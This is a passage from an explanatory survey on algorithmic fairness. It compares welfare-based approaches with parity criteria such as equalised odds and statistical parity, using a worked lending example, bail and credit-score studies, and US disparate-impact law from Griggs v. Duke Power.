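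Third parties matter even more in criminal justice. Suppose the same counts describe defendants again, the score is the probability of rearrest, and each rearrest stands for one offence against a victim from the offender's own group. Detaining 500 people in each group, instead of 700 in A and 300 in B, releases 200 more defendants in A and detains 200 more in B. It also leads to 160 more offences in A and 40 fewer in B. If detention lowers a defendant's welfare by 1 and an offence lowers its victim's welfare by 2, each group's total welfare falls by 120. If we counted only defendants, A would appear to gain 200.

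Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, treats deciding whom to count as the first step in any welfare judgement, and asks whether to include non-citizens, future generations and animals. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) gives separate utilities to the decision-maker, the decision subjects and a social planner who cares about how welfare is spread across groups. The planner can consider that the same refusal does less harm to people with money or family to fall back on.

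### Accuracy under a parity constraint

A designer who instead maximizes a classifier's accuracy under a parity constraint gives every mistake the same weight, and so can miss large differences in welfare. If the lender approves the 300, 500 or 700 highest scorers in each group, its decisions are correct for 68% of applicants in all three cases, but its profit is 240, 40 or −160 respectively.

Liang and Lu asked whether any designer of this kind could be maximising social welfare without knowing it. In their example, an algorithm decides whom to treat for an illness based only on which of two equally large groups each patient belongs to. Suppose 80% of group 1 need the treatment and 20% of group 0 do. A patient gets utility 1 from the right decision and 0 from the wrong one. A planner who cares about welfare treats everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, which gives each group an average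 utility of 0.8.

That policy violates equalised odds as badly as possible, because patients with the same need always get treatment in one group and never in the other. Since the algorithm's only input is the patient's group, it can meet equalised odds only by treating both groups at the same rate. The two groups' averages then add up to 1. Treating everyone gives 0.8 and 0.2, and treating a random half gives 0.5 and 0.5. Both are worse than 0.8 for each group, and a planner who dislikes inequality objects to the first even more than a utilitarian does. Relaxing the constraint slightly wouldn't help, because the planner's policy creates a gap of 100 percentage points in treatment rates.

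The general proof uses the same construction. It covers equalised odds, either of its two conditions alone, and statistical parity, with any measure of accuracy. On the welfare side, it covers any function that applies an increasing, concave function to each group's average utility, provided that people with different needs don't all prefer the same decision.

1. Let the algorithm observe only group membership.
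2. Let a share δ of group 1 do better with treatment, and the same share of group 0 do better without it.
3. If δ is close enough to 1, the planner's only optimal policy is to treat all of group 1 and none of group 0.
4. Each of the parity criteria requires the same treatment rate in both groups.
5. The two designers therefore choose differently in this population, so their rules are different.

The two designers can still agree in some cases under this result. If most people in both groups need the treatment, both designers may treat everybody. The result's condition on preferences also excludes the case where a loan is worth 1 to everyone. In that case, a planner who counted only applicants' welfare would approve all of them, which satisfies statistical parity.

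One could object that a regulator who wants equal opportunity in lending does not care about every conceivable population. Liang and Lu reply that neither approach, as its supporters present it, depends on particular facts about the population. They conclude that parity constraints need a justification of their own, which may well exist. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) found a closer connection. They showed that the best policies for trading profit against welfare are equivalent to a rich class of profit-maximising policies under fairness constraints. The two results are probably compatible. One can often choose welfare weights that reproduce a constraint in one population, but the same weights need not reproduce it in another, as Su found with implied utilities.

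Liang and Lu also describe a general problem that includes both approaches, in which the designer maximises some benefit minus a penalty for unfairness. A parity constraint makes the penalty for any violation infinite, so no gain in welfare can justify breaking it. A welfare function makes the penalty finite, equal to the welfare lost through inequality between the groups, compared with giving both groups the average. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) works between these extremes. It allows any utilities for decision subjects and any degree of fairness, including a version that scores a policy by how its worst-off group fares.

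### When does a welfare function recommend parity?

Chen and colleagues studied when alpha-fairness leads to parity. In their model, an institution can select a fixed number of people. Each person has a baseline utility and gains or loses some utility if selected. To maximise welfare, the institution ranks people by how much selecting each one would add to welfare, then selects from the top.

Suppose an applicant in A has a baseline of 4 and would gain 2 from a loan, and an applicant in B has a baseline of 1 and would gain 1. With α = 0, the lender should choose the applicant in A, who gains more. With α = 1, the loan adds log(6/4) = 0.41 for the applicant in A and log(2/1) = 0.69 for the applicant in B, so the lender should choose the applicant in B.

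Chen and colleagues gave the disadvantaged group a lower baseline and let the benefit of selection vary within each group. In one scenario, the disadvantaged group tended to benefit somewhat less from selection, and the institution selected 60% of everyone. Alpha-fairness produced statistical parity when α was 0.833. At α = 1, a common benchmark also called the Nash bargaining solution, it usually selected a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the other group. Someone who accepts that benchmark will therefore often think that parity selects too few people from the disadvantaged group.

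The opposite happens when selection can hurt people. In another scenario, selection would harm a third of the disadvantaged group, as a loan harms borrowers who default and are evicted. Parity then required a higher α. When the institution selected 80% of the population, no value of α produced parity, because alpha-fairness never recommends selecting someone whom selection would harm.

Chen and colleagues are more critical of the other criteria. They find that when the institution selects as many people as are qualified, it can achieve equal opportunity only by selecting exactly the qualified people, so a concern with fairness has no role to play. When it selects fewer, predictive parity usually holds automatically, because everyone it selects is qualified.

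Both findings depend on the assumption that an institution can pick qualified people before unqualified ones within each group, which a real lender cannot do. The lender's equalised-odds policy from earlier makes 1,000 loans, and exactly 1,000 applicants would repay, but the true positive rate is only 71% in each group. With imperfect prediction, equal opportunity can hold without perfect accuracy, and predictive parity can fail when places are scarce. The conclusions about statistical parity are more secure because they don't depend on who is qualified.

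*End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) applies alpha-fairness twice, first to the people within each group and then to the resulting group scores. It separately measures the fairness of predictions by how evenly errors are spread across the groups.

### Keeping predictions separate from preferences

In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) argue that a planner who cares more about one group should still make her predictions as accurate as possible. They treat fairness as part of what she wants from the decisions based on those predictions.

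The longer version, *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), describes a planner who has a limited number of places and assigns a weight to good outcomes in each group. She ranks people by their predicted outcome multiplied by their group's weight. This amounts to using the same predictions whatever the weights, with a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose she can make 1,000 loans, and a repaid loan in B has a weight of ψ compared with 1 in A. A low scorer in B is then worth 0.2ψ and a high scorer in A is worth 0.8. If ψ is below 4, she chooses the lender's original policy. If it is above 4, she gives every loan to B. Approving 500 people in each group is optimal only when ψ is exactly 4, and many other policies are then equally good.

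This holds even when the records are biased. A planner who thinks B's repayment records understate how reliable its members are can predict the recorded outcome as well as possible and then correct for the bias. She would ignore the data only if she believed they contained no information about true repayment. Removing group membership from the data would make the bias harder for her to correct.

Past biased decisions can lead to predictions that favour the group those decisions harmed. If judges release Black defendants only when their risk is especially low, those released will reoffend less often than released white defendants, and an algorithm trained on released defendants will predict lower risk for Black defendants.

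Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. Often nobody has defined the outcome precisely, as when health systems used cost to stand for medical need. Predicting the wrong outcome accurately is little help. The planner must also control the cut-offs herself and know roughly how the records are biased.

Private firms usually control the algorithms and have other aims. Rambachan and colleagues therefore also model a regulator who faces some firms that are prejudiced against a group. If firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator does best to let them use any characteristic that helps prediction, and there is less discrimination than when humans make all the decisions. Without disclosure, the best rules look like existing bans on disparate treatment and tests for disparate impact. The model assumes that average outcomes are the same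 across groups for people whose other characteristics are the same, and that the regulator wants only to prevent discrimination, not also to reduce existing inequality.

### Profit, welfare and power

Kasy goes further, arguing that most of the fairness criteria protect the decision-maker's interests. In his example, a company promotes the employees it expects to add most to profits. Its algorithm predicts that one Black employee is likely to have children and another to care for elderly relatives, and neither gets promoted. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximises profit. Kasy thinks the relevant question is how the decisions affect people's welfare, within groups as well as between them.

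To support the argument, he proves that a profit-maximising decision-maker comes close to meeting both predictive parity and equalised odds as its predictions approach perfection. The result does not extend to statistical parity, because a lender who knew exactly who would repay would still approve more people in A.

The proof has little force for realistic predictions. Kasy's formula puts an upper limit on the gap in true positive rates, but for the lender that limit is over 250 percentage points, which rules out nothing. The formula would limit the gap to 10 points only if the lender misjudged fewer than 1% of its applicants, with the mistakes split evenly between the two kinds. The lender already makes as much profit as its information allows, yet its true positive rates are 27 points apart. Meeting equal opportunity can therefore require a profit-maximising lender to give up profit. Kasy's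 argument about the label is stronger, because equal opportunity gives a claim to people who would repay, and they are the customers the lender wants.

*Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) describes cases in which fairness and welfare move in opposite directions. In one, an employer who can't tell candidates apart hires all of them, because on average they are worth the wage. Predictive parity fails because the groups differ in average productivity. With perfect information, the employer hires only productive people, so predictive parity holds, but the other candidates no longer get jobs.

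They also used the COMPAS data to estimate how changing the scores would affect time in jail.

| | Scores adjusted in favour of Black defendants | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending among those rated higher-risk, Black and white | 67% and 55% | 64% and 60% | 100% and 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black and white | 49 and 37 | 53 and 29 | 66 and 43 |
| Gap in days for the middle half of all defendants | 24 | 25 | 60 |

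Predictive parity improves from left to right. The racial gap in jail time roughly doubles between the first two columns, from 12 days to about 23, and stays there under perfect prediction. Inequality among all defendants more than doubles. These estimates depend on the strong assumption that defendants with the same recorded features would have spent equally long in jail if they had received the same score. They also count only defendants' time in jail, although perfect prediction might have prevented many crimes.

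Kasy and Abebe then reverse the problem and ask what welfare weights would make an existing policy optimal, as Hu and Chen had done in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018). They interpret the weights as a measure of power. If a loan is worth 1 to anyone and costs society the same whoever gets it, the lender is acting as if high scorers mattered more than low scorers, who make up 70% of B. But if a borrower loses 3 by defaulting, a low scorer is better off without a loan, and the lender could refuse one while caring a great deal about that person. Inferring power from the weights therefore requires first knowing what the decisions are worth to people.

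Kasy extended the argument in his 2025 book *The Means of Prediction*, where he proposes giving the public democratic control over what algorithms maximise, for example through randomly chosen citizens' panels. Autor (2026), in a largely favourable review, writes that Kasy does not fully settle whether the argument is specific to AI or applies to concentrated corporate power in general.

### Can anyone compare people's utilities?

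Every welfare figure in this example assumes that a unit means the same for the lender, A and B. *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021) describes measures that try to allow such comparisons by combining facts about a person's life, such as health or income, with that person's preferences. Kasy lists simpler options, including legal rights, resources and opportunities. Choosing any of these measures involves value judgments.

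The choice of zero point is a particular difficulty for alpha-fairness, which works only with positive utilities. Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant to everyone's utility if some are negative, but this can change the ranking. For example, adding 100 to each number for Nagel's two children switches the choice at α = 2 from the city to the suburb, although the gains and losses are the same.

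Kasy's method for estimating welfare also requires data the lender doesn't have. Among people with the same features, some must have received each possible decision. The lender has never approved a low scorer, so its records don't show how a loan would affect one.

These difficulties don't favour parity criteria, because those criteria also rely on comparisons of welfare. Equal opportunity, for example, serves equal welfare only if a loan matters equally to good borrowers in both groups. A planner also often needs only rough estimates. Moving 200 loans to B's low scorers helps them, on average, only if defaulting harms a borrower less than a quarter as much as repaying benefits one. Evidence about evictions and damaged credit records might show whether this condition holds, without exact figures for the harm or the benefit.

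### Discrimination as a wrong in itself

A more basic objection is that a welfare function can rank a discriminatory policy as highly as a fair one. Utilitarian and standard prioritarian rankings satisfy a condition called Anonymity, so they depend on how many people are at each level of well-being, not on who those people are. Suppose the lender has money for 900 loans and 1,000 high scorers who would benefit equally. It could draw lots, or reject 100 people in B because its manager dislikes them. If everyone started equally well off, both policies leave the same number of people at each level. Worse, if the manager enjoys rejecting them, a utilitarian who counts every preference would have to rank the prejudiced policy higher. Rawls's thick veil was partly a response to this problem, since his choosers don't take existing desires as given.

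A utilitarian can reply that discrimination does further harm, such as humiliating people and discouraging those who expect to be turned away. These harms are real, but on this view the wrong depends on them, and they might not occur if a lender kept its prejudice secret. Giving group B extra weight would make the planner object to the manager's policy, but also to an honest lottery that happened to go against B, so it doesn't identify what was wrong with the manager's reasons.

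Kasy treats discrimination as one of the mechanisms that produce unequal welfare, and so as something a government might act on. Someone who thinks discrimination is wrong in itself can add a separate prohibition to a welfare function. Prioritarianism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry defines it, only ranks outcomes, which leaves room for moral limits on how to bring them about. A rule against rejecting people out of prejudice would then apply even where breaking it raised total welfare. Enforcing that rule requires evidence about why the lender rejected someone, which neither a welfare total nor a confusion matrix contains.

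## Can meeting a criterion hurt the people it is meant to protect?

The lender can satisfy equal opportunity without making any extra loans to group B. As shown earlier, turning away 210 of A's high scorers at random lowers A's true positive rate to B's. Each of them would have earned the lender 0.4 on average, so this costs it 84. Raising B's rate to A's would mean lending to about 516 of B's low scorers at an average loss of 1.4 each, or about 720 in total. A lender that cares about profit will therefore lower A's rate rather than raise B's.

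The same reasoning gives the most profitable way to meet each criterion.

| Criterion the lender must meet | Loans in A | Loans in B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 700 | 300 | 400 |
| Equal opportunity | 490 | 300 | 316 |
| Statistical parity | 300 | 300 | 240 |
| Equalised odds | 550 | 450 | 130 |

Only equalised odds brings B any more loans. They go to 150 low scorers, of whom 120 would default.

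These results depend on the groups being the same size. The more applicants A has, the more it costs the lender to turn away A's high scorers. Once A has more than 3.5 times as many applicants as B, the cheapest way to meet statistical parity is to lend to B's low scorers instead. For equal opportunity, the lender switches at about 8.6 times. So a parity rule may give a small minority many more loans, but give no additional loans to a group as large as the other one.

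### When the rule takes loans from the worse-off group

Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the group that already gets fewer loans. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, give an example in which a bank, like the lender here, gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default. Scaled up to 300 applicants per group, the first group has 200 people with a 75% chance of repaying and 100 with a 25% chance. In the second group, 100 people are certain to repay and 200 are certain to default. The bank makes 200 loans in the first group and 100 in the second.

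The second group gets half as many loans, but its true positive rate is 100%, compared with 86% in the first group. To equalise the rates, the bank refuses about 14 of the second group's 100 good borrowers. If a loan is worth the same to everyone, the rule has hurt the group that was already worse off.

Ben-Porat and colleagues trace the harm to a mismatch between the utilities a regulator assumes and the ones people have. They prove that a rule equalising the assumed welfare of two groups cannot hurt the disadvantaged group if the assumed and actual utilities agree on which group that is. Anyone in that group who would have got a loan without the rule still gets one. In the lender example, B is disadvantaged under both, so nobody in B loses a loan under equal opportunity. The theorem doesn't guarantee that B gains anything, and the rule could equalise assumed welfare just by making A worse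 off.

The proof also assumes that no applicant expects a loan to leave them worse off. Ben-Porat and colleagues write that this assumption can be relaxed, but the lender example suggests that it cannot. Suppose A is five times the size of B and, as before, borrowers gain 2 by repaying and lose 3 by defaulting. For every 1,000 applicants in B, statistical parity then leads the lender to approve 400 low scorers, who each expect to lose 2. This lowers the group's total welfare from 300 to −500, even though everyone agreed that B was the disadvantaged group.

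### Can a stricter standard leave both groups worse off?

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, studied what happens as a designer gradually tightens a criterion. They began with the question described earlier, of what welfare weights would make a classifier's decisions optimal. If there is a fixed number of favourable decisions to hand out, such weights always exist, and Hu and Chen give them as

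w = k / m

where m is what a person gains from a favourable decision and k is a constant. Hu and Chen hope that calculating the weights behind a real classifier will expose whose welfare it favours.

For yes-or-no decisions, this formula gives every classifier the same weights, because a person's gain m is the difference between approval and refusal, whichever they got. Under those weights, all ways of handing out 1,000 loans are equally good. An inequality is more informative. The lender's choices are optimal only if weight times gain is at least as large for each person it approves as for each person it refuses. If a loan would do twice as much good for a refused applicant as for an approved one, the refused applicant's weight can be at most half the approved applicant's.

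Hu and Chen's main result concerns support vector machines, a standard method that draws a boundary through the data and approves everyone on one side of it. The designer sets a tolerance, ε, for unfairness. Comparing decisions directly makes the mathematics difficult, so engineers often limit the covariance between people's group and their distance from the boundary instead. Hu and Chen measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who get a favourable decision.

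1. As the designer lowers ε, the boundary moves gradually.
2. At first nobody crosses it. The measured unfairness falls because people's distances from the boundary have changed, but every decision stays the same. The classifier fits the data less well and no applicant gains.
3. Eventually somebody crosses, and it may be someone going from approval to refusal. That person's group is then worse off, the other group gains nothing, and the fit is worse again.
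4. If people from both groups cross in that direction, both groups lose.

An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another is better for someone and worse for no one. A designer who always prefers the smaller ε will sometimes choose such an outcome, which violates a principle most welfare economists treat as basic.

Hu and Chen then tried this on the Adult dataset, US census records used to predict income, with men and women as the groups. The constraint began to change the classifier at a tolerance of about 0.175. As they tightened it further, the groups' shares of favourable predictions fluctuated, and looser settings Pareto-dominated some stricter ones.

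The proof establishes that such settings exist, but not how often a designer would end up with one. The Adult test is only an analogy for loans or jobs, because nobody receives anything when a model predicts that they have a high income. Step 2 happens only because the constraint applies to a stand-in for approval rates, since a gap in actual approval rates cannot shrink unless somebody's decision changes.

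The conclusion holds despite these objections because the lender's figures support it without any stand-in. If borrowers again gain 2 by repaying and lose 3 by defaulting, the most profitable policy that meets equalised odds lowers total welfare from 700 to 550 for A and from 300 to 0 for B, and lowers the lender's profit from 400 to 130.

### Loans that lower credit scores

Borrowers who default find it harder to borrow later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that makes one round of loans. Each borrower's credit score then rises if they repay and falls if they default. A policy causes "active harm" to a group if the group's average score falls, and "relative harm" if the average ends up lower than it would have if the bank had simply maximised profit.

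Suppose that repaying raises a credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 50. The lender's high scorers then gain 30 points on average from a loan, and its low scorers lose 30. Under the original policy, B's average rises by 9 points. Suppose also that A makes up 88% of applicants and B 12%. The most profitable way to meet statistical parity is then to lend to 70% of B, including 400 low scorers in every 1,000 B applicants, and B's average falls by 3 points. Equal opportunity does not cause this harm here, because the lender would still rather turn away people in A than lend to more people in B.

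Liu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. They assume that any loan a bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's score on average, which is plausible because a bank can lose the whole loan but gain only the interest. Under this assumption, maximising profit never lowers a group's average score, while statistical parity and equal opportunity can each raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. Over-lending is more likely when the disadvantaged group is small. In some populations statistical parity lowers the group's average score and equal opportunity raises it, and in others the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can also make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it otherwise would if that group is sharply divided between strong and weak applicants, as in Ben-Porat and colleagues' example.

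A criterion helps when it leads the bank to approve people who are slightly too risky for the bank but can still expect to benefit from a loan. In this example, a borrower's credit score is expected to rise if the chance of repaying is above 50%, while the bank requires at least 67%. Loans to people in between would raise their scores at a small cost to the bank. Nobody in the example's group B is in that range, but a real group might have many such people. A criterion is also more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, because the bank is then lending that group too little to begin with.

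Liu and colleagues tested their predictions in simulations based on American credit-score data from 2003, and the results agreed with the theory under several assumptions about profits and score changes. The data supplied the scores and repayment rates, but nobody followed actual borrowers after a bank adopted a parity rule. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal does not hurt the applicant's score.

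Liu and colleagues suggest replacing parity with the more direct aim of raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible within a limit on the bank's lost profit. For this lender, that would leave B's loans as they are. How well the approach works depends on how accurately the bank forecasts the effects of loans on people, and they acknowledge that its usefulness for regulation depends on this.

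### A more favourable result from 2026

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, used the same credit data and a similar model, and found cases in which fairer lending later recoups its cost. They compared policies that were efficient on existing data, meaning that none could be made fairer without costing the lender something, and judged each by the population it would produce.

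An applicant in B with a 65% chance of repaying falls just below the lender's cut-off, and the lender expects to lose 0.05 on a first loan to them. If they repay and their chance of repaying the next loan rises to 75%, the next loan is worth 0.25 to the lender. If they default, the lender refuses them next time. The second round is therefore worth about 0.16 to the lender on average, compared with nothing if the lender had refused the first loan.

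Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish a Rawlsian policy, which aims to reduce the burden on the worse-off group and never lowers any group's approval rate, from an egalitarian policy, which aims to narrow the gap between groups and may do so by approving fewer people in the better-off one. For the Rawlsian aim, they prove that giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice if lending to disadvantaged applicants at the cut-off makes them, on average, less costly for the lender later than refusing them would. Some fairer policy then does at least as well for both sides, and better for one. For the egalitarian aim, the lender's later gain from the disadvantaged group must also exceed its loss from the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other.

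On the credit data, policies that gave fairness only a small weight were Pareto-dominated when the lender's costs came only from loans it had made. These results, too, come from simulations with assumed changes in scores. The argument applies to people close to the cut-off and does not justify approving someone with a 20% chance of repaying. A bank that planned two rounds ahead would make the marginal loans even without a fairness criterion, so in this model the criterion partly corrects for short-sightedness.

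Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender can benefit when borrowers default, if it counts wrongly refused applicants as errors alongside bad loans. Someone whose chance of repaying has dropped from 65% to 30% is easier to classify correctly. Measured fairness can also improve because people are worse off. If refusals damage people's prospects, some of those refused will stop being good risks, and a measure that counts only refusals of good risks will include fewer refusals. An auditor who saw both accuracy and measured fairness improve could not conclude that anyone in B was better off.

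### The cost of parity in bail decisions

In criminal justice, meeting a fairness criterion may harm future victims of crime. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, asked how an algorithm could best protect the public while meeting various fairness criteria. For several criteria, the best algorithm detains people above risk thresholds that differ by race. Because the safest rule generally changes when a criterion is imposed, the researchers concluded that public safety and the usual criteria are in tension.

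The running example shows roughly how large the effect can be. Suppose again that the lender's counts describe defendants, the score is the probability of rearrest, and a court detains 1,000 people.

| Policy | Detained in A | Detained in B | Rearrests among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain everyone who scores 0.8 | 700 | 300 | 200 |
| Equalised odds | 550 | 450 | 290 |
| Equal detention rates | 500 | 500 | 320 |

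To meet equalised odds, the court releases 150 high-risk people in A and detains 150 low-risk people in B, 120 of whom would not have been rearrested. A's defendants benefit, but A as a whole may lose more from the extra offences than it gains, as in the earlier detention example.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that such estimates measure accuracy against records of rearrest, which racial disparities in policing can distort. An adjustment may therefore improve predictions of crime even if it worsens predictions of rearrest. They reanalysed the COMPAS data with methods designed to separate the causal effect of race from correlation, and found racial bias in the data that common prediction models made worse. They conclude that fairness constraints on COMPAS do not reduce "the type of accuracy that matters."

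The more the records overstate reoffending in A, the less harm equalised odds does. In the example, it adds 120 rearrests in A and prevents 30 in B, a net increase of 90. If only half of A's recorded rearrests reflected real offences that B's members would also have been caught for, the net increase would be 30. It would disappear only if the share were a quarter or less.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. The lack of such data is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of what is lost by requiring fairness, and an equally good reason to be cautious about the claim that nothing is lost. Their argument is strongest where a better label is available for comparison, as when researchers checked predictions of medical costs against measures of illness.

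### People who respond to the classifier

Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, consider people who know how a classifier works and choose their behaviour accordingly. They first distinguish accuracy from welfare. A more accurate classifier helps someone who dislikes both kinds of error and hurts someone who benefits from both. It could help or hurt someone who likes one kind of error as much as they dislike the other, such as an applicant who wants a loan whether or not they can repay it.

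Patty and Penn then interpret error rates in terms of welfare. They call a classifier envy-free if nobody, before being classified, would rather belong to the other group. When preferences don't depend on group membership and there are only two possible decisions, a classifier is envy-free exactly when its error rates are equal across groups. The lender's classifier is not envy-free, since a good borrower in B would have a better chance of a loan in A. A classifier is prejudice-free if nobody would want to change groups after learning their decision, and Patty and Penn show that under similar conditions this amounts to predictive parity. The lender's classifier is prejudice-free. The impossibility theorems imply that a classifier generally cannot be both envy-free and prejudice-free.

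With three or more possible decisions, such as a loan at a low rate, a loan at a high rate and a refusal, equal incentives no longer guarantee equal error rates. Even with only two, envy-freeness compares groups without measuring how well anyone does, so a lender that refused everybody would satisfy it.

Levelling down can also weaken the incentive to become a good borrower. In Penn and Patty's later model, described above, that incentive depends on the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

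| Policy | Incentive in A | Incentive in B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53 points | 53 points |
| Equal opportunity, by refusing 210 people in A | 37 points | 53 points |
| Equalised odds | 42 points | 42 points |

The original policy gives both groups the same incentive to be a good risk, despite its unequal error rates. Equal opportunity reduces group A's incentive, and equalised odds reduces both groups' incentives, because random refusals and approvals make being a good risk matter less. If applicants can improve their finances before applying, fewer would find it worthwhile.

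Equal error rates do not always have this drawback. Patty and Penn cite a 2020 model by Jung and colleagues in which an algorithm designed only to discourage crime typically also equalises error rates. In Patty and Penn's own hiring model, hiding applicants' group membership from the employer can help both sides, hurt both, or help one at the other's expense. The effect depends on how applicants expect employers to behave, and it cannot be determined from the error rates alone.

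### Helping the worse-off group instead

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, attribute much of the harm to how engineers enforce criteria. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Unequal error rates may be a useful sign that a model works badly for one group, but software that simply forces the rates to be equal can hide that sign without fixing the problem.

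Weerts and colleagues' main example is the method that Hardt and colleagues proposed along with equalised odds, which gives each group its own threshold and, where necessary, randomises some decisions. Changing a threshold trades one kind of error for another but cannot make the underlying scores more informative. If a model predicts less well for one group at every threshold, the method can equalise error rates only by making its predictions for the other group worse. Randomising also means that two identical applicants can get different decisions, and Weerts and colleagues point out that the method does not limit how many people this affects.

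They also describe how statistical parity can hurt the people it is meant to help. Suppose poor access to good food has given one group a higher rate of a deadly disease, and doctors offer preventive treatment to patients whom a model flags as likely to develop it. Requiring the model to flag both groups at equal rates would mean flagging fewer people in the sicker group, so some people in that group would go without treatment. Treating the groups as if they had the same rate of disease would worsen the injustice that made one of them sicker.

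The alternative is to improve predictions for the group the model serves badly, through better measurement or by training the model to reach an adequate standard for every group. The rent records described earlier improve the lender's predictions for B, raising both B's true positive rate and the lender's profit. Weerts and colleagues accept that this approach will not always work, since sometimes the available data cannot predict the outcome any better.

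Lowering one group's rate is also less wasteful when places are scarce, as they note for job interviews. Suppose the lender can fund only 500 loans and gives 350 to high scorers in A and 150 to high scorers in B, for true positive rates of 45% and 32%. Moving 40 loans from A to B makes both rates 40%. Profit stays the same, and B gains as much as A loses. When money is plentiful, refusing 210 people in A does not make more loans available to anyone else.

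Egalitarians reply instead that levelling down may be fairer even when it is a bad idea. The levelling-down objection, which Parfit made famous, is that equality cannot be worth having if it can only be achieved by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Someone who values equality alongside other things can accept that refusing 210 high scorers in A is worse overall and still hold that it removes one unfairness. The Pareto principle concerns which outcome is better overall, so a Pareto improvement is not necessarily fairer. Hu and Chen's result is therefore a clearer objection to always choosing the fairer classifier than to calling it fairer.

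Levelling down sometimes seems right overall. If a bank gave a discount only to customers of one religion and could not afford to extend it to everyone, most people would want the bank to withdraw it, even though the other customers would save nothing. The discount is objectionable because the bank is expressing a preference for one group. The lender, by contrast, applies one cut-off to everybody, so turning away 210 of A's high scorers would not end any such favouritism.

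## How does discrimination law define fairness, and which criteria resemble it?

The lender applies one cut-off to everybody and never looks at an applicant's group. Under US law, this is a good defence against a claim of disparate treatment, which depends on why the lender refused someone, but not against a claim of disparate impact, which depends on how a rule affects a group and whether the lender has a good enough reason for it. Neither doctrine requires any particular rate to be the same in every group.

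### Disparate treatment

A lender commits disparate treatment if it rejects people because of their race or sex, or sets a higher cut-off for one race or sex than for another. Two lenders with identical confusion matrices can therefore be in different legal positions, if one used a single cut-off and the other selected people by race or sex.

The technical rule closest to the ban on disparate treatment is to keep group membership out of the classifier. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, point out that machine-learning papers often treat the two rules as equivalent. They differ when someone deliberately uses a proxy for group membership. The bank described earlier never entered anyone's race into its model, but it committed disparate treatment because it scored people by postcode in order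 to refuse Black applicants.

If nobody can prove a discriminatory purpose, it is harder to say when a neutral trait counts as a proxy for a protected one. In 1979 the US Supreme Court declined to treat a preference for military veterans as a preference for men, although almost all veterans were men, partly because it disadvantaged men as well as women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several competing accounts of what makes a trait a proxy. On one account, the trait must correlate strongly with the protected trait. On another, it must predict the outcome only because of that correlation. On a third, which Hellman has defended, the answer depends on whether past injustice explains the correlation.

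These accounts disagree about whether a postcode is a proxy in the earlier lender example. A postcode predicts repayment even among people of the same group, so it is not a proxy under the account based on predictive value. Under Hellman's account, it is a proxy if housing discrimination is why most of group B lives in the south.

### Classification and subordination

Legal scholars find two aims in US discrimination law, anti-classification and anti-subordination. Chien and colleagues take this distinction from work by Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel. Anti-classification is the view that institutions should not sort people by protected traits at all, which is close to the qualified individualism that Hunter and Schmidt described in 1976. Anti-subordination is the view that the law should break down hierarchies between groups, even if that means considering group membership. Supporters of both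 views would condemn a manager who refuses people in group B out of dislike, but they would disagree about a lender that lowered its cut-off for B to make up for decades of exclusion.

Lazar and Stone's principle matches anti-subordination better than any of the standard criteria do, because it applies only to systematically disadvantaged groups. Statistical parity is symmetrical, so a gap of 40 points in favour of B violates it as much as one in favour of A, whereas anti-subordination depends on which group has been subordinated.

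### Griggs and the three steps of disparate impact

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power ran a power station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. When it dropped that policy, it began requiring a high-school diploma for transfers out of the labour department. On the day the Civil Rights Act took effect, it also introduced two aptitude tests for new recruits to the better-paid departments. The pass marks were near the national median for high-school graduates, so the tests alone would have screened out about half of them.

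A lower court had found no discriminatory purpose and ruled for Duke Power. The Supreme Court reversed without disputing that finding. The company's requirements disqualified Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones, and Duke Power had not shown that the requirements were related to the work. White employees without diplomas, hired before the rule, were still doing their jobs well and winning promotions.

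"The touchstone is business necessity," Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*. He wrote that Congress had targeted "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" and had banned preferences for any group, "minority or majority", but had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications.

In 1989 the Supreme Court made these cases easier for employers to win, by requiring them only to produce some evidence of a business justification. Congress reversed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which amended the section of the U.S. Code on *Unlawful employment practices* (2010). A case now has three steps:

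1. The claimant proves that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer proves that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

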